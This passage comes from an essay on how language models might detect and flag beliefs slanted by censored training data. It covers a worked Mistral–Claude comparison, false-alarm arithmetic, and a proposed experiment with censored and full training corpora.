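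| Compare languages | All 140 pages are in the local language or translated from it | No independent foreign account exists in the corpus |
| Search the web without the copied text | A later yearbook shows that the town lost about 300 residents that year | Something happened that the report does not explain |

The model could then attach this flag to its answer:

> This account comes from one state news agency report, which 140 websites copied or translated. I found no independent report in any language. Local newspapers covered repairs at 11 of 12 similar dams in detail, so their reports on Orlec are probably missing. The town also lost about 300 residents that year, which the official account doesn't explain.

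The flag identifies the source, its language, and what is probably missing. A reader could check each part and look for the missing newspapers in a library. The flag leaves open whether the dam failed, because an evacuation or a closed factory could also explain the fall in population.

A general disclaimer such as "My training data may contain biases" is true of every answer, so it gives the reader no particular reason to doubt the story about Orlec.

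Real answers show the same difference. GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media falsely reported as captured. One of Mistral's eight answers added that Russian claims of territorial control "are sometimes exaggerated", which would apply to any Russian military announcement, true or false. Claude reported that everything it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Defense Ministry, and listed the independent monitors whose confirmation it had looked for and not found. Claude's warning was much more useful, but it came from a web search, so it reveals nothing about the model's training data. Mistral's other answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact, so testing a flagging method only once can mislead.

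### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly good test would raise many false alarms, because most beliefs don't come from censored sources. Suppose a model holds 1,000 beliefs, of which 50 are slanted by censorship. A test that catches 80% of the slanted beliefs and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 40 slanted beliefs and 95 that aren't slanted.

| | Slanted | Not slanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
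| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are right. A user who discarded every flagged belief would lose more than two sound beliefs for each slanted one removed. For at least half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of the sound beliefs.

Researchers could apply a second test with the same error rates to the 135 flagged beliefs. If the two tests made independent mistakes, about 32 slanted and 10 sound beliefs would remain flagged, so roughly three-quarters of the flags would be right. But the second test would also clear 8 slanted beliefs, bringing the total missed to 18 of the 50. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different tests often make the same mistakes about obscure events.

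Testing only subjects where censorship is likely helps more. If researchers tested only beliefs about politically sensitive accidents in a country with a controlled press, perhaps half would be slanted. Out of 1,000 such beliefs, the original test would give 400 true flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. But people might choose the subjects by their own political expectations and never check for censorship elsewhere.

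False alarms can also make people distrust accurate information. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research in which alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more skeptical of credible reports. A model that flagged every official statement could lead someone to ignore an accurate flood warning. The model should therefore grade its flags, adding a mild note when a belief rests on one source and a strong warning only when several independent checks agree.

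### A fair test

The 80% and 10% in this calculation are assumptions, because no one has measured these rates for censorship. Measuring them requires a corpus in which researchers know exactly what is missing. Sindlinger and colleagues provide a good starting point, since they trained models with and without chosen facts and confirmed that the removal had worked. A test of recognition could go as follows:

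1. Take an open corpus of news and apply a censor's rule to one copy, such as deleting every report that blames officials for deaths in an accident. For half of the affected events, add a false official account.
2. Find naturally scarce topics to serve as controls. These should be similar accidents that nobody censored but that have as few reports as the censored events have left.
3. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the censored copy. Replace the deleted text with unrelated text so that both models train on the same amount, and repeat the training with several random starts.
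4. Check that the deletion worked. The full model should rate the true account of an event as more probable than false alternatives, and the censored model should not.
5. Ask both models the same neutral questions about all the events, without mentioning censorship, and record what they flag and why.

The naturally scarce topics are essential, as some invented results show. Each number is the percentage of events that a model flags.

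| Censored events, censored model | Same events, full model | Scarce topics, censored model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% | The model guesses from the subject |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | The model reacts to any lack of text |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | The model detects something about the removal |

Only the result in the last row would be evidence of recognition, and researchers could not distinguish it from the result in the second row without the scarce topics. To test level 3, they would also need a third copy of the corpus, with text removed by an ordinary quality filter. To test level 4, they would need true official accounts as well as false ones.

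Researchers should run the external methods on the same models. This would show, for example, whether tracing the corpus catches more of the false accounts than asking in a second language, and how many sound beliefs each method flags.

The biggest weakness is scale. A university can afford to train models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, but these may be too weak to reason about gaps, so their failure would tell us little about the leading models. A cheaper alternative is to use a capable, already trained model and an invented country. Researchers could write the country's newspapers, yearbooks and memoirs, make a censored version, and continue training one copy of the model on each version. Because the country is invented, neither copy could have read the missing reports elsewhere. However, the models would see the new text all at once and late in training, which could make a gap easier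 to notice than one left by censors in an ordinary corpus.
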